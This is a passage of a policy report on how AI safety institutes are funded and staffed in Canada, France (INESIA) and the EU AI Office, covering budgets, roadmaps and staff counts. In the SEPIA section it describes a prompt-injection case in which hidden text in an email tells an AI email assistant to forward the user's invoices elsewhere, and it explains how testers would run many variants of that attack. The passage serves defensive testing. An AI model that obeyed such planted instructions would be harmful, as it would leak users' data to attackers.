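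The C$1 million in Alignment Project awards is separate from the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reported for 2025. The C$2.4 million is the exact total for the ten Catalyst grants and two Solution Networks, which are the 12 projects in CIFAR's review of the year. The Alignment Project awards came a month after the review and raised the number of projects to 16. CIFAR counts the awards as part of its program, so the money probably comes out of the C$27 million it receives from the government.

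### What the National Research Council has done

The 2025 briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada names some subjects of the 13 government-directed projects but gives no titles, costs, researchers or results. The department's web page for the institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, did not list the projects in July 2026.

That page also links to the institute's first blog article, posted on 8 July 2026, about what evaluators should disclose when they report a test, and to the international network's research agenda on AI-generated content, which Canada wrote with other members. According to the briefing note, the institute also helped to publish joint test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools at the Paris summit in February 2025. The National Research Council's scientists may have done some of this work, but neither the page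 nor the note credits them.

Secrecy could explain part of the gap. A government has good reason not to publish a method of attacking its own systems, and companies may share information only on condition that it stays private. The institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on research and testing. The government plans to take a stake in the company, which would give the government a financial interest in favourable results. But confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the titles of all 13 projects, since some deal with ordinary academic subjects such as deepfake detection and safe robotics. Council scientists may also have published papers without mentioning the institute, which would make the work public but hard to connect to the C$50 million.

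The CIFAR directors, by contrast, have said that their program's work will generally be public and open source. Outsiders can ask CIFAR's researchers what became of a named project, but they cannot do that with the National Research Council's share of the money, and they cannot tell whether the council has achieved more or less than CIFAR.

### Is CIFAR spending too slowly?

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. That is 9 percent of the C$27 million total, and 44 percent of the C$5.4 million CIFAR would have each year if the total were spread evenly over five years.

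The agreement that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada registered lasts 4.4 years rather than five, although it covers parts of five financial years. Dividing by 4.4 raises the even amount to C$6.1 million a year and lowers the share awarded in 2025 to 39 percent.

Start-up time explains some of the shortfall. CIFAR appointed the directors a month after the agreement began and announced the research council in February 2025. Applications for the first grants closed on 27 February, and CIFAR announced the winners on 4 June, almost seven months into the agreement. The Solution Networks took until November. The government had expected a slow start and planned no payment to CIFAR before April 2025.

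Measuring by calendar year also understates the pace of the awards. All four rounds fell within the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, for which the government planned to pay CIFAR C$6 million. The awards totaled about C$4.1 million, or 68 percent of that.

The C$2.4 million includes both years of the Solution Networks' grants, so CIFAR probably paid out less than that in 2025. If CIFAR pays each project one year at a time, the first instalments from all four rounds total about C$2.9 million, or 48 percent of the planned payment. The share from federal safety money may be a little lower, because Canada's International Development Research Centre co-funds the network that studies how language models treat speakers of Nigerian Pidgin.

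| What CIFAR awarded or owed | Amount (C$ million) | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards in calendar 2025 | 2.4 | Whole agreement, 27 | 9% |
| Awards in calendar 2025 | 2.4 | One even year, 5.4 | 44% |
| First instalments, 2025–26 | About 2.9 | Planned payment, 6 | 48% |
| All awards, 2025–26 | About 4.1 | Planned payment, 6 | 68% |

CIFAR must also pay for staff, meetings and the review of proposals. These costs alone would explain the calendar-year gap only if they took C$3 million of the C$5.4 million, or 56 percent, which would be extraordinary for a grant program. The gap for the 2025–26 financial year is C$1.9 million, and administration could plausibly account for part of it.

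CIFAR may also have funded safety work at the national AI institutes. Its review of 2025 highlights a Vector Institute study of the reliability of 11 leading AI models and a Mila project on the dangers of companion chatbots, neither of which is among the 12 projects that make up the C$2.4 million. Amii (2026) also describes building up its own trust and safety team that year as a partner in the program. If CIFAR paid for any of this work from the C$27 million, it has spent more on safety research than the total of its announced awards. However, the institutes have other sources of income and may have paid for the work themselves.

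The program is behind an even pace. By 31 March 2026, 32 percent of the agreement's time had passed and CIFAR had announced awards worth 15 percent of the money. When the government promised the institute another C$50 million that June, CIFAR still had most of its original share to award. A slow start, together with costs that do not appear as awards, is a more likely explanation than neglect. A lack of good proposals is an unlikely cause, since CIFAR funded more projects than it had planned in its 2026 Catalyst round.

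About C$22.9 million of the C$27 million remained for the last three years. Even if administration takes 15 percent of the whole C$27 million, CIFAR would have to award an average of C$6.3 million a year to spend the rest, about 50 percent more than in 2025–26. Two-year projects would also have to start by the end of March 2027 to finish before the agreement ends. A few more Solution Networks would use the money fastest, but CIFAR had no call open for new ones in March 2026.

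## How France set up INESIA without a budget of its own

France began with existing institutions, whereas Canada's government promised money first and worked out the institute afterwards. On 31 January 2025, France announced that four public bodies would work together on AI evaluation and security under the name INESIA. It created no new agency to employ people or hold money. The state set aside €36 million for the work in its investment plan, but five months after the launch it had not committed or paid any of it.

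### The launch

Clara Chappaz, then the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA a week before the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. She said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", according to InDiplomacy, which relayed the foreign ministry's account. Campus France reported the economy ministry's reasoning that because the state wanted the economy to adopt AI, it also had to anticipate the risks and needed tools to make AI secure in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education and industry. Canada's reasoning was similar. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government press kit from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, presents INESIA as a way to acquire the resources for creating trust, alongside education and public debates in "AI cafés".

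The idea of sharing the work among existing bodies predated INESIA's launch. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a forum post written before the summit, reported that the government had decided to create a National Center for AI Evaluation as a joint organisation involving Inria, the computer-science research institute. INESIA looks like a broader version of that plan.

The defence secretariat (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy, and the enterprise directorate (DGE), which handles industrial policy, steer INESIA. This arrangement suits an institute that is supposed to protect the country from AI risks and help French companies sell AI. The two aims could conflict if, for example, a test found a serious weakness in a French developer's model just before its release. Both bodies would want the developer to fix it, but SGDSN would have reason to keep the details secret and DGE to limit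 the commercial damage.

### What the four members already did

The national laboratory, LNE, has the longest record in testing. By February 2025 it had been measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotics systems. Most of this experience predates today's chatbots. It shows that LNE can design and run a fair test, but it is weaker evidence that LNE can test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities.

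Inria provides INESIA with researchers. In 2020 it launched RegalIA, which builds software for examining the algorithms of large platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb, particularly how they set prices and rank offers, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). Public authorities use the project's expertise to find out what an algorithm does in practice. Inria has also coordinated the research part of France's national AI strategy since 2018, which gives it ties to university laboratories across the country.

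PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, is in the economy ministry and works with Inria's RegalIA team. It is the INESIA member closest to the regulators the institute is meant to support.

The fourth member is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to SGDSN, one of the two steering bodies. For the summit, ANSSI published *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis it led of how attackers can exploit AI systems. Experts from Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, as did specialists from the data-protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. Germany's and Canada's cybersecurity agencies were among the foreign partners that signed the English version.

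When INESIA launched, Inria had held agreements with each of the other three members for several years and had been working with them on AI evaluation for more than a year. France supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint test of AI models led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. A newly founded agency would have struggled to contribute to such a test within its first few weeks.

### An institute that cannot employ anyone

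Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI program, confirmed that INESIA has no legal personality. It therefore cannot sign an employment contract, buy computers or receive a grant in its own name. One of its members or a ministry has to do these things on its behalf, so its researchers stay on the members' payrolls.

The accounts of the launch from Campus France, LNE and Inria contain no budget, staff count or promise of new posts. LNE's does mention support from France 2030, the state's investment program for new technologies. The national audit court later found an amount for the money France dedicated to the institute.

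### €36 million in the investment plan

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, lists what the state planned to spend on each part of the second phase of its AI strategy, which ran from 2023 to 2025. France 2030 financed the whole phase. The list includes €36 million for the evaluation and security of models, which the audit court describes as the creation of INESIA.

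The table below gives the court's figures for each item in INESIA's part of the strategy as of 30 June 2025. It shows the money allocated (which the court calls "programmed"), the part committed to a recipient and the part paid out.

| Item | Programmed (€ million) | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI components for embedded devices | 65.6 | 65.6 | 18.3 |
| European microelectronics project | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
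| Evaluation and security of models (INESIA) | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test facility for decentralised computing | 24.9 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Low-energy AI for local authorities | 18.7 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepGreen, an open-source AI platform | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Test facilities for four sectors | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Total | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |

INESIA had the third-largest amount of the seven items. It was the only one with nothing committed, which accounts for the entire gap between the €221 million programmed and the €185 million committed. The state had not yet chosen an operator, the public body that would manage the money and pass it on. The other items already had one or drew on an existing program. INESIA depends on this choice more than most recipients because it has no legal personality and therefore no bank account of its own.

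The zeros may reflect timing more than neglect. INESIA was five months old, while the government had announced most of the other items between 2021 and 2023. The first commitment came 20 months after the announcement for the test facilities in four sectors and seven months after it for DeepGreen. Only the program for local authorities took about a month. Any France 2030 decision above €15 million also needs approval from an executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months according to the Cour des comptes. If the state treated INESIA's €36 million as one decision, it was unlikely to commit any of the money by June.

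The plan included dedicated funding for INESIA, but none had reached anyone by mid-2025, so the claim that it had no dedicated funding was right only about money received by then. The institute lacked a budget of its own, meaning a regular yearly sum under its control. The court does not specify how many years the €36 million has to last, so any annual figure would be a guess.

INESIA's allocation is 3.4 percent of the €1,055 million that the state planned for the second phase of the AI strategy, about two-thirds of which went to research and higher education. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts that advised the government in March 2024, had proposed a €10 billion fund called "France & AI" to help companies grow. The government did not adopt that proposal, but in February 2025 it promised the same amount for the sector by 2029 through the public investment bank,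 Bpifrance. INESIA's allocation is 0.36 percent of that. The two are not strictly comparable, because the bank buys shares that it may later sell, whereas money spent on testing is not recovered, but they give an idea of the government's priorities in the weeks around the summit.

### SGDSN's 18 new posts

France 2030 pays for projects with an end date. Permanent posts come from the ordinary state budget, so a lasting commitment to INESIA would be most visible there. The 2026 budget bill gave SGDSN, which steers INESIA, 18 additional full-time equivalents, but these are not necessarily for the institute.

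The Sénat's *Mission « Direction de l'action du Gouvernement »* (2025), an opinion on the bill from a committee of the upper house, ties the posts mainly to cybersecurity and to defence against foreign interference. Three go to Viginum, a service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate. For the rest, the committee cites a growing workload at SGDSN, and above all at ANSSI. The agency has to regulate companies under NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, and supervise the bodies that check connected products under the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law.

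The committee mentions INESIA once, as one of several promising projects, in a passage that otherwise criticises the government's AI policy for a lack of ambition and investment. It gives no funding or staffing figures for the institute, and it dates INESIA's creation to 3 February rather than 31 January. The opinion covers only the prime minister's services and some independent authorities, so it would not show posts for INESIA at Inria, LNE or PEReN. Some of the new people at ANSSI may spend part of their time on AI evaluation, but the 18 posts should not be counted as INESIA staff.

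SGDSN grew, but the prime minister's services as a whole shrank by seven full-time equivalents, so the new posts did not increase state employment overall. The same part of the budget lost 25 full-time equivalents at a planning commission, the government's communications service and a training institute for civil servants. In such a budget, the government would probably have had to cut a post elsewhere for each new one in AI evaluation.

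### Why the members' budgets cannot be added together

INESIA's four members all do other work, so adding up their spending would give a large but meaningless figure for INESIA. The 2026 bill raises the budget line for security and defence coordination, which includes ANSSI, from €406 million to €431 million. One year of that line is twelve times the whole €36 million. Almost all of it pays for work that would continue if INESIA closed, such as responding to cyberattacks on ministries and hospitals. LNE measures many things besides AI, and Inria's researchers work across computer science.

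Counting no staff is equally wrong, because paid staff at the member organisations do the institute's work. Suppose ten people at each of the four members spend a fifth of their time on INESIA. All forty could truthfully say they work for it, but the state would actually be providing 40 × 0.2 = 8 full-time equivalents. Publishing such a figure would require each member to record how its staff divide their time.

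Finished work is also hard to attribute. Le Voyer said that Inria had contributed, through INESIA, to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI. He almost certainly meant the analysis that ANSSI led, because Inria's experts helped to write it and it appeared at the summit. But ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release from 12 February, describes the conclusions presented there as the product of the preceding months. INESIA was then 12 days old, so it existed for at most the final stage of the work.

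The same happened with a public ranking of language models, which Inria built with LNE, the AI company Hugging Face and others to compare how well models handle French. Some of the questions come from the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam. Le Voyer presented the ranking as part of Inria's work through INESIA, while the Cour des comptes credits Inria and lists the ranking separately from the institute. Both descriptions are honest, because INESIA consists of its members and all its output is also theirs. A list of publications under INESIA's name therefore cannot show how much of the work France would have done without the institute.

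### The case for pooling

The most obvious advantage of using existing institutions is speed. When France started its AI strategy in 2018, it relied on existing programs so that it could make announcements and begin work quickly, and its use of existing institutions for INESIA follows the same logic. A new agency would have needed a legal basis, a director, premises and a recruitment campaign before its first test. Its most likely recruits would have come from Inria and LNE, which had much of the state's experience, and losing them might have weakened both institutions.

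Le Voyer argues that nobody can make progress on evaluation without access to the forefront of research, so a public research institute has to be part of the effort. His colleague Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, observed that many teams around the world study how to evaluate models but nobody organises their work, while new models come out every month. If lack of organisation is the main problem, it makes sense to set up a common program among existing teams rather than create another separate team.

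INESIA's wide remit strengthens this argument. Most safety institutes concentrate on the most advanced models. According to Le Voyer, INESIA is also meant to supply measurements and test methods for all the systems that the EU AI Act regulates, covering properties such as reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. These systems include medical imaging tools and warehouse robots, which LNE already knows how to test and a small new institute staffed with language model specialists would not.

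The Cour des comptes gives the arrangement some support, despite its many complaints about the complicated management of the AI strategy. It counts INESIA among the initiatives that put France at the forefront of work on trustworthy AI, and notes that France was the only EU member state setting up a safety institute within the international network. It recommends putting INESIA into practice and does not ask the government to replace it with an independent agency.

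### The case against

A year before INESIA's launch, the French think tank Institut Montaigne called for a more substantial body, a French AI authority, in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). A dedicated public body was therefore already an option in French debate before the government chose to pool existing resources.

The best evidence for the financial objection comes from the audit court, though it was writing about the strategy in general. In the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, ministries paid for much of the work by redeploying money from existing programs. The court warned in 2023 that this gave recipients no assurance of lasting funds and made spending hard to track. When it reviewed the subject again in 2025, officials had great difficulty reconstructing reliable figures for those years. INESIA's members contribute staff in much the same way, so in a few years it may be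 just as hard to work out what they contributed.

The €36 million is easier to trace but not much safer from cuts. During the second phase, the government cut funding for the main AI research centres from €450 million to €360 million, and for a program to help smaller companies adopt AI from €25 million to €10 million. It also postponed €40 million for research chairs to the third phase. Like INESIA, the chairs had no operator and no committed money, so they are the closest precedent. Less money will be available for anything postponed to the third phase, since the amounts announced for it were far below those of the first two, according to the court.

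Competing priorities may limit INESIA's work more than a lack of money. ANSSI's new duties under EU cybersecurity law are binding, and companies will complain if it performs them late. ANSSI faces no comparable pressure to finish an AI evaluation on time. Unless INESIA's teams have their own machines or priority access, they will also have to compete with scientists who are building models for time on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer that French researchers use to train and evaluate large models. Demand for Jean Zay is more than five times what it can supply.

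An independent body would not necessarily have been better funded. France's data-protection authority, the Cnil, has its own legal status and its own budget line of about €31 million. It estimated that it needed 15 more full-time equivalents in 2026, partly for its work under the AI Act, but the government's bill included no additional posts for it.

But the Cnil could at least quantify its shortage, and Michel Masset, the senator who examined the bill for the committee, proposed ten more posts in response. Nobody can do the same for INESIA without knowing how many people it has. This is the most serious weakness of the French arrangement, and correcting it would not require a new agency. The members could publish a single table each year showing the staff time and money they devote to the institute. In 2023, the audit court recommended a summary budget document for all AI policy, and by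 late 2025 the government had only partly complied.

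## INESIA's work plan and the project money behind it

INESIA had no published plan in its first year. In February 2026 it released a roadmap for 2026 and 2027 with eleven projects, but LeMagIT's account of the roadmap mentions no budget or staff for any of them. That September, Inria launched a €13.5 million research program on AI evaluation. The program covers many of the same topics as the roadmap, but its formal link to INESIA is unclear.

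### The eleven projects

The roadmap has three groups of projects (regulation, systemic risks and performance) and a strand of shared work. LeMagIT lists four projects in the first group and three in the second. The total is eleven if the open challenges count as one project and the shared work as three.

| Group | Project | What it must deliver | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Tools for regulators | Evaluation tools for the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the AI Act | Not named |
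| Regulation | Legal updates | Quarterly meetings to keep members informed about the AI Act | DGE |
| Regulation | Detectors of AI-generated content | An open-source reference library for testing detectors | ANSSI and PEReN, with Viginum's help |
| Regulation | SEPIA | Security tests for AI products | ANSSI (lead), Inria and LNE |
| Systemic risks | Measuring systemic risks | Research priorities, assessments of safeguards and test datasets | Members jointly |
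| Systemic risks | AI agents | Similar work on systems of agents | Members jointly |
| Systemic risks | International network | A firmer place for France among the safety institutes | Not named |
| Performance | Open challenges | Competitions on specific evaluation tasks | Not named |
| Shared work | Research monitoring | A watch on new studies and methods for all three groups | A working group |
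| Shared work | Scientific events | Annual science days | A working group |
| Shared work | Infrastructure | Software and hardware for evaluating AI systems, with datasets, test scripts and rankings | A working group |

The number of projects is a poor measure of the work involved. One official can organise a quarterly meeting, but a shared testing infrastructure needs engineers and computing power for as long as it runs.

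The detector project is among the most concrete. To test a detector, a regulator needs a collection of text, images, audio and video of known origin, so that it can count how many fakes the detector misses and how many genuine items it flags. Such a collection could be used to check Maura Grossman's complaint in Canada that commercial detectors often flag genuine material.

LeMagIT mainly criticises INESIA for giving no public dates for the most important deliverables. The missing dates matter for the regulators' tools, for example. When the roadmap came out, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, as *The National Law Review* reported in July. INESIA could therefore deliver the tools in the last month of its roadmap and still be on time, but French authorities would have had no chance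 to practise with them.

Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, said that with the roadmap France was giving itself the means to evaluate and secure the most advanced systems. The roadmap sets priorities but does not give the money and staff time behind each project, which would be needed to show those means.

### SEPIA

SEPIA (*Sécurité des produits IA*, or security of AI products) started in 2025, before the roadmap. ANSSI leads it and works with Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and the CESTI, the licensed laboratories that test ordinary security products in France. The project covers AI systems that an attacker might target and cybersecurity products that use AI.

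The team first catalogues known attacks and the defences against them, and it was already cataloguing attacks in February 2026. It then has to turn this catalogue into evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a product with the owner's permission. For example, an attacker could send a message to an AI email assistant with hidden text telling it to forward the user's invoices to another address. A SEPIA test might include hundreds of variants of that message and record how often the assistant forwards the invoices.

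A short test can miss a weakness because an attack on a language model may fail many times before it succeeds. The same is true of the rare chatbot failures that Bei Jiang studies in Canada. SEPIA will have to specify how many attempts an auditor makes and what failure rate is acceptable. Otherwise, two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

Third-party auditors are to carry out the tests, and LeMagIT expects ANSSI to certify these auditors. Under the existing French system for security products, a company that wants a certificate pays a licensed laboratory for the evaluation, and ANSSI supervises. If SEPIA works the same way, it could ease INESIA's staffing problem, because testing capacity could grow without many more civil servants. The state would still need enough experts to keep the catalogue current and judge the auditors' work.

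### Measuring systemic risks

The project on systemic risks is meant to counterbalance developers' own assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, which makes their results hard to compare. Outside researchers and companies such as the French firm Giskard test for some risks, including the manipulation of information. According to LeMagIT, the public generally has to rely on developers to assess the risks of offensive cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is slightly overstated, since Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models for such risks, but France still depends on either the companies or a foreign government for these tests.

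INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess methods of reducing risks, and build test datasets. A dataset might contain 200 hacking tasks ranked by how long each would take an expert. Evaluators would give every model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, then count the successes. To measure how much protection the developer's safeguards provide, they could run the tasks again with the safeguards switched off and compare the results. They could do the first run with ordinary customer access but would need the developer's help for the second.

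The roadmap also calls for open-source components, which works better for test scripts than for this kind of dataset. Once hacking tasks are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model's high score may then reflect memory rather than skill. Public tasks on biological weapons could be dangerous. INESIA will probably have to publish its software and keep some of its questions secret.

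INESIA intends to take the same approach to AI agents. Members of the international network consider agents a major challenge even though the testing of language models has improved. An agent can use tools and act over many steps, so evaluators have to build a realistic environment for it as well as write the questions.

The planned deliverables are components of an evaluation, so INESIA could complete the project as described without testing any specific frontier model. It may well intend to run such tests, but it has not publicly committed to a number of models or a date.

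### Inria's €13.5 million program

Inria's new program will study how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service, dates Inria's announcement to 22 September. It places the program within Inria's role as the state's agency for digital research programs and within France 2030, which is therefore very probably the source of the money. According to Inria (2025), the state entrusts it with managing the agency, which plans national programs and brings research partners together. Inria can therefore pass some of the €13.5 million to universities and other institutes.

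LaLIST does not specify how long the program will last or how many posts or teams it will fund. As a rough guide, if a researcher costs €90,000 a year, €13.5 million pays for 150 years of work, or 50 full-time equivalents for three years or 30 for five. This assumes that Inria spends nothing on computing, travel or administration, so the real number is likely to be lower. Some of the researchers may also already have permanent posts.

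The program may predate INESIA, although its funding is newer. In May 2024, eight months before the institute's launch, Inria and LNE signed a framework agreement to set up an "AI Evaluation" program through a joint evaluation centre. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), the two intended to involve universities and research bodies across France and to develop methods to help implement the EU's AI rules. The 2026 program has the same name and a very similar purpose. LaLIST does not mention INESIA, so the program could be one member's contribution to the shared work or a separate Inria project that INESIA will use.

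The €13.5 million may also be part of the €36 million for INESIA in the state's investment plan. In June 2025 the €36 million still had no operator, and Inria was an obvious candidate because it already managed national research programs. Both sums come under France 2030 and pay for the evaluation and security of AI. France 2030 decisions above €15 million need the prime minister's approval, which might explain why the state would release a smaller part first. If the €13.5 million is part of the €36 million, 37.5 percent of the original allocation had been assigned to a recipient by September 2026. Until the government confirms or rules out the connection, adding the two sums to get €49.5 million risks counting the same money twice.

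INESIA still has no budget of its own and cannot receive the €13.5 million itself, but one of its members now has money reserved for research on AI evaluation. France therefore no longer pays for such work only by redeploying staff, and the claim that INESIA has no dedicated funding needs rewording. A more accurate criticism is that the known money is for a program, that its duration is unclear, and that nobody has shown how much of it will pay for INESIA's eleven projects.

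### The €655 million for AI and the 2027 budget

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced an additional €655 million for AI through France 2030. The money is intended for infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors, according to Journal du Net's *France 2030 : Sébastien Lecornu annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* and Public Sénat's *IA : la France débloque 655 millions d’euros pour accélérer sa souveraineté numérique*. Neither article mentions evaluation or INESIA.

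Some of the money under "research" could still go to evaluation. The Inria program came three months later and is part of the same investment plan, so the €13.5 million might come from the €655 million, of which it would be 2.1 percent. But the program could equally draw on the older €36 million.

Other parts of the June announcement will create more systems to evaluate. The government plans to give about a million civil servants an assistant built on models from the French company Mistral, and to add a public health assistant to the national health insurer's website. Ministries will also have to show how they use AI when they negotiate their budgets, which gives them a financial reason to adopt it quickly. The announced priorities include no matching sum for checking whether the systems are reliable.

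The 2027 finance bill, which the government presented on 1 October, offers no evidence that INESIA will get a regular budget in 2027. Boero (2026) reports in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the bill has no article on AI and that the €655 million is not clearly visible in it, despite the creation of a dedicated authority called ARIANE. The lack of an article is weak evidence that there is no money, because articles in a French finance bill mostly set tax and spending rules. The amounts appear in tables for broad policy areas, where a research program of a few million euros a year would be hard to find. France 2030 can also spread a commitment over several years.

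The French state has been willing to staff a dedicated AI body in defence. In March 2024 Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, announced the ministry's AI agency, which was to have 300 people and a research branch at the École polytechnique.

### What INESIA and its members have produced

The members' best documented joint work is still the cyber-risk analysis from the weeks around INESIA's launch. According to ANSSI, 19 foreign partners signed it. The institute itself contributed little to either this analysis or the French-language model ranking.

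Later results are harder to find. LeMagIT reported in February 2026 that the members had been active during 2025, and SEPIA's catalogue of attacks was under way. But neither LeMagIT nor Alliancy, which covered the institute in July and November, mentions an INESIA evaluation of a named frontier model. Some results may be confidential, especially those on cyberattacks, and at the end of 2026 the roadmap had another year left. But INESIA was almost two years old by then, so it was harder to attribute a delay in publishing results to the start-up period.

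Under the Franco-German agreement of July 2026, INESIA will cooperate with Germany's recently founded safety institute, which Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* identifies as DE-AISI. The two governments want Europe to be able to test models itself rather than leave the task to private laboratories or foreign authorities. If each institute specialised, the two could avoid building the same tests.

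In November 2026, LNE joined the technology company Capgemini and the consulting firm Wavestone in a consortium to do evaluation work for the EU AI Office. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consortium will develop tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities and support the Office's enforcement of the AI Act. Capgemini, which leads the consortium, will also carry out technical assessments on demand.

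This work overlaps with INESIA's project on systemic risks, and LNE's engineers could apply what they learn in one to the other. The contract could also draw them away from INESIA's roadmap, since contracts usually have deadlines and a client to satisfy, while most INESIA deliverables have no public date. The contract is evidence of LNE's standing as an evaluator, but it is not an INESIA output.

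### Access to models and the Paris Call

Inria's director, Bruno Sportisse, told journalists in November 2026 that the pace of AI required public researchers to do very high-level work urgently and to change their methods drastically. He said few experts had expected systemic risks to grow so fast. When asked which criteria evaluators should use, he referred to the international safety report led by Yoshua Bengio and said the real question was how Inria could develop its own. His answer suggests that Inria, INESIA's largest research member, had not settled on a public set of criteria nine months into the roadmap.

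Sportisse wants closer relations with developers, but their goodwill may not be enough to secure access to their models. Journal du Net reported that the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models. While such an order applies, a French laboratory cannot test those models. Access is therefore partly a diplomatic problem, which INESIA's scientific members cannot solve by themselves.

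President Emmanuel Macron discussed the subject with governments and companies on 9 November. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that he had also invited AI researchers and practitioners. The outcome was a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models' capabilities.

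Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The announcement included no timetable and no penalties for noncompliance.

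A public directory would make INESIA's contribution easier to judge if each entry named the evaluator. The common framework could also save the institute from designing every test alone. But the Call will help French evaluators only if developers give them enough access to check the developers' results, and if INESIA's members have staff free to do it. Britain and Japan used the meeting to promote the expertise of their own safety institutes. Libnanews doesn't mention a similar offer involving INESIA, but its article is short and may have left one out.

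## The EU AI Office's budget, hiring targets and total staff

The EU AI Office has its own staff, unlike France's INESIA, but neither has its own budget. In late July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, about the number the European Commission had announced for the summer of 2024. A press report that month also described 38 more recruits, but the Commission had only advertised those jobs. The best-known figure for the Office's budget, €46.5 million, comes from a think tank that cites no document for it.

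### Targets and staff since 2024

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, writes in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the Act when EU legislators reached agreement on it in December 2023. This was the first staffing promise, made shortly before the Office was created.

A few weeks later the Commission told diplomats from the member states that the whole Office would need about 100 people, 80 from outside the Commission and 20 transferred from within it. These numbers come from the minutes of the meeting, which Euronews had seen (Kroet, 2024, *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would pay for the Office, and governments also wanted assurance that it would have enough staff.

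The target soon rose. The Commission presented the Office's structure on 29 May 2024, and the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. The Commission could not have recruited many people in 18 days, and Voss counted about 85 staff in December. This figure of 140 was probably the Office's planned size, which the Gazette combined with the date the new structure took effect.

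In 2025, a year after its launch, the Office had more than 100 experts, according to *The European AI Office*, an article on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu. By the autumn it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to at least 160.

The Office still had fewer than 160 staff seven months after the deadline. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the number at "more than 140" in reply to a question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). On 30 July a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff (Soares, 2026, in *Brussels Gains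 New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission may have hired all 35 people and lost others. Transformer found that at least two employees had left for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, but about 15 people would have had to leave to explain the whole difference.

| Date | Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 80 additional staff for the AI Act | Commission, according to Voss | Posts to fill |
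| Early 2024 | About 100 (80 recruited, 20 transferred) | Commission, in minutes reported by Kroet | Posts to fill |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Commission, in the Law Society Gazette | Posts to fill |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Voss | People |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | data.europa.eu | People |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Transformer | People |
| Autumn 2025 | 35 more by the end of the year | AI Office, in Transformer | Posts to fill |
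| June 2026 | More than 140 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | People |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Commission official, in Soares | People |

The staff figures appear to be headcounts, since none of them is in full-time equivalents. Voss was campaigning for a larger Office and so had a reason to prefer a low number, but his figure of 85 fits the later ones well. The Commission's web page, *European AI Office*, still gave "more than 125 staff" in May 2026, although it was updated that month to mention a new political agreement. That phrase is still true of an office with 145 people, so it does not show whether the Office is growing.

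Between December 2024 and July 2026 the Office gained about 60 people, or three a month. It reached the size announced in May 2024 about two years late.

### How many of the staff were new

The plan for 80 recruits and 20 transfers suggested that most of the Office's staff would be new to the Commission, but in the first year most probably were not. According to Transformer, the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds, in March and July 2024. It published its first call for legal and policy staff only in December, a week before Voss's article. Even if all 27 specialists had started work by then, they would have made up less than a third of the 85 people he counted.

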